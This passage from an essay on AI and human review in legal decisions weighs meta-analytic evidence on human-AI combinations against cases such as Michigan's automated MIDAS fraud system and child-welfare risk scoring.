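They apparently have not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 |
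| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI scores higher than about 70 per cent of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the average pairing of a person with AI outperforms only about 36 per cent of the results that the better of the two gets alone.

The value of a human reviewer therefore depends on how the law would otherwise have the decision made. Adding AI usually helps a person who would otherwise decide alone, but adding a person to a superior machine usually reduces accuracy. A better model can widen the gap between the combination and the AI alone while still improving the combination, so the 2024 results do not support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better AI models may lead to worse outcomes. In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI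 when it was better than they were.

Results differed widely between the experiments behind these averages. Fewer than one result in ten included a measurement of the AI working alone, which supports Lobel's complaint about missing comparisons. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the agents' work. An average is also of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters, which may be why a legislator wants a reviewer.

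Two findings suggest ways to improve a combination without removing anyone. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of the work, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern for feedback when they compared each combination in the 2024 data with the better of the two alone:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
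|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 | +0.30 |

An explanation may help people only if they can find out when it was wrong. The evidence for this is tentative, because both figures for feedback are consistent with no gain and none of the studies varied the feedback.

### The case for keeping someone

Michigan has tried removing people from fraud decisions. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud and send them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check. If they failed to answer, the system charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases that a person had also reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person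 in every finding of fraud.

The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap in error rates does not measure what the reviewers contributed. The 44 per cent error rate in reviewed cases also gives little support for human review. Lobel could fairly reply that a duty to automate would apply only to systems that outperform people, and that Michigan should not have used this one. But a legislature has to know whether a system outperforms people before it removes them, and Michigan did not find this out until an audit after the system was in use.

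Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to removal on different grounds. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. They think the difference is greatest when a decision requires moral judgement or concerns someone's life. The argument about counting is weaker now that language models can read letters and interview notes as well as numbers, but the moral objection does not depend on what a machine can read. A family court has to weigh a child's safety against the harm of separating her from her parents, and no record of past outcomes contains the correct weighting.

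Child welfare also provides evidence for combining people with machines. Lobel cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' abilities and reduced the risk of invasive investigations. Because the tools assisted caseworkers rather than replacing them, the study supports using AI more than it supports removing people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another study, of a risk score used to screen calls about children, in which results were better when staff could consider further information and override the score. This worked best where staff had experience of making such decisions without the system. Agencies that have automated their screening will find such people harder to recruit each year, as Bainbridge foresaw for automated plants.
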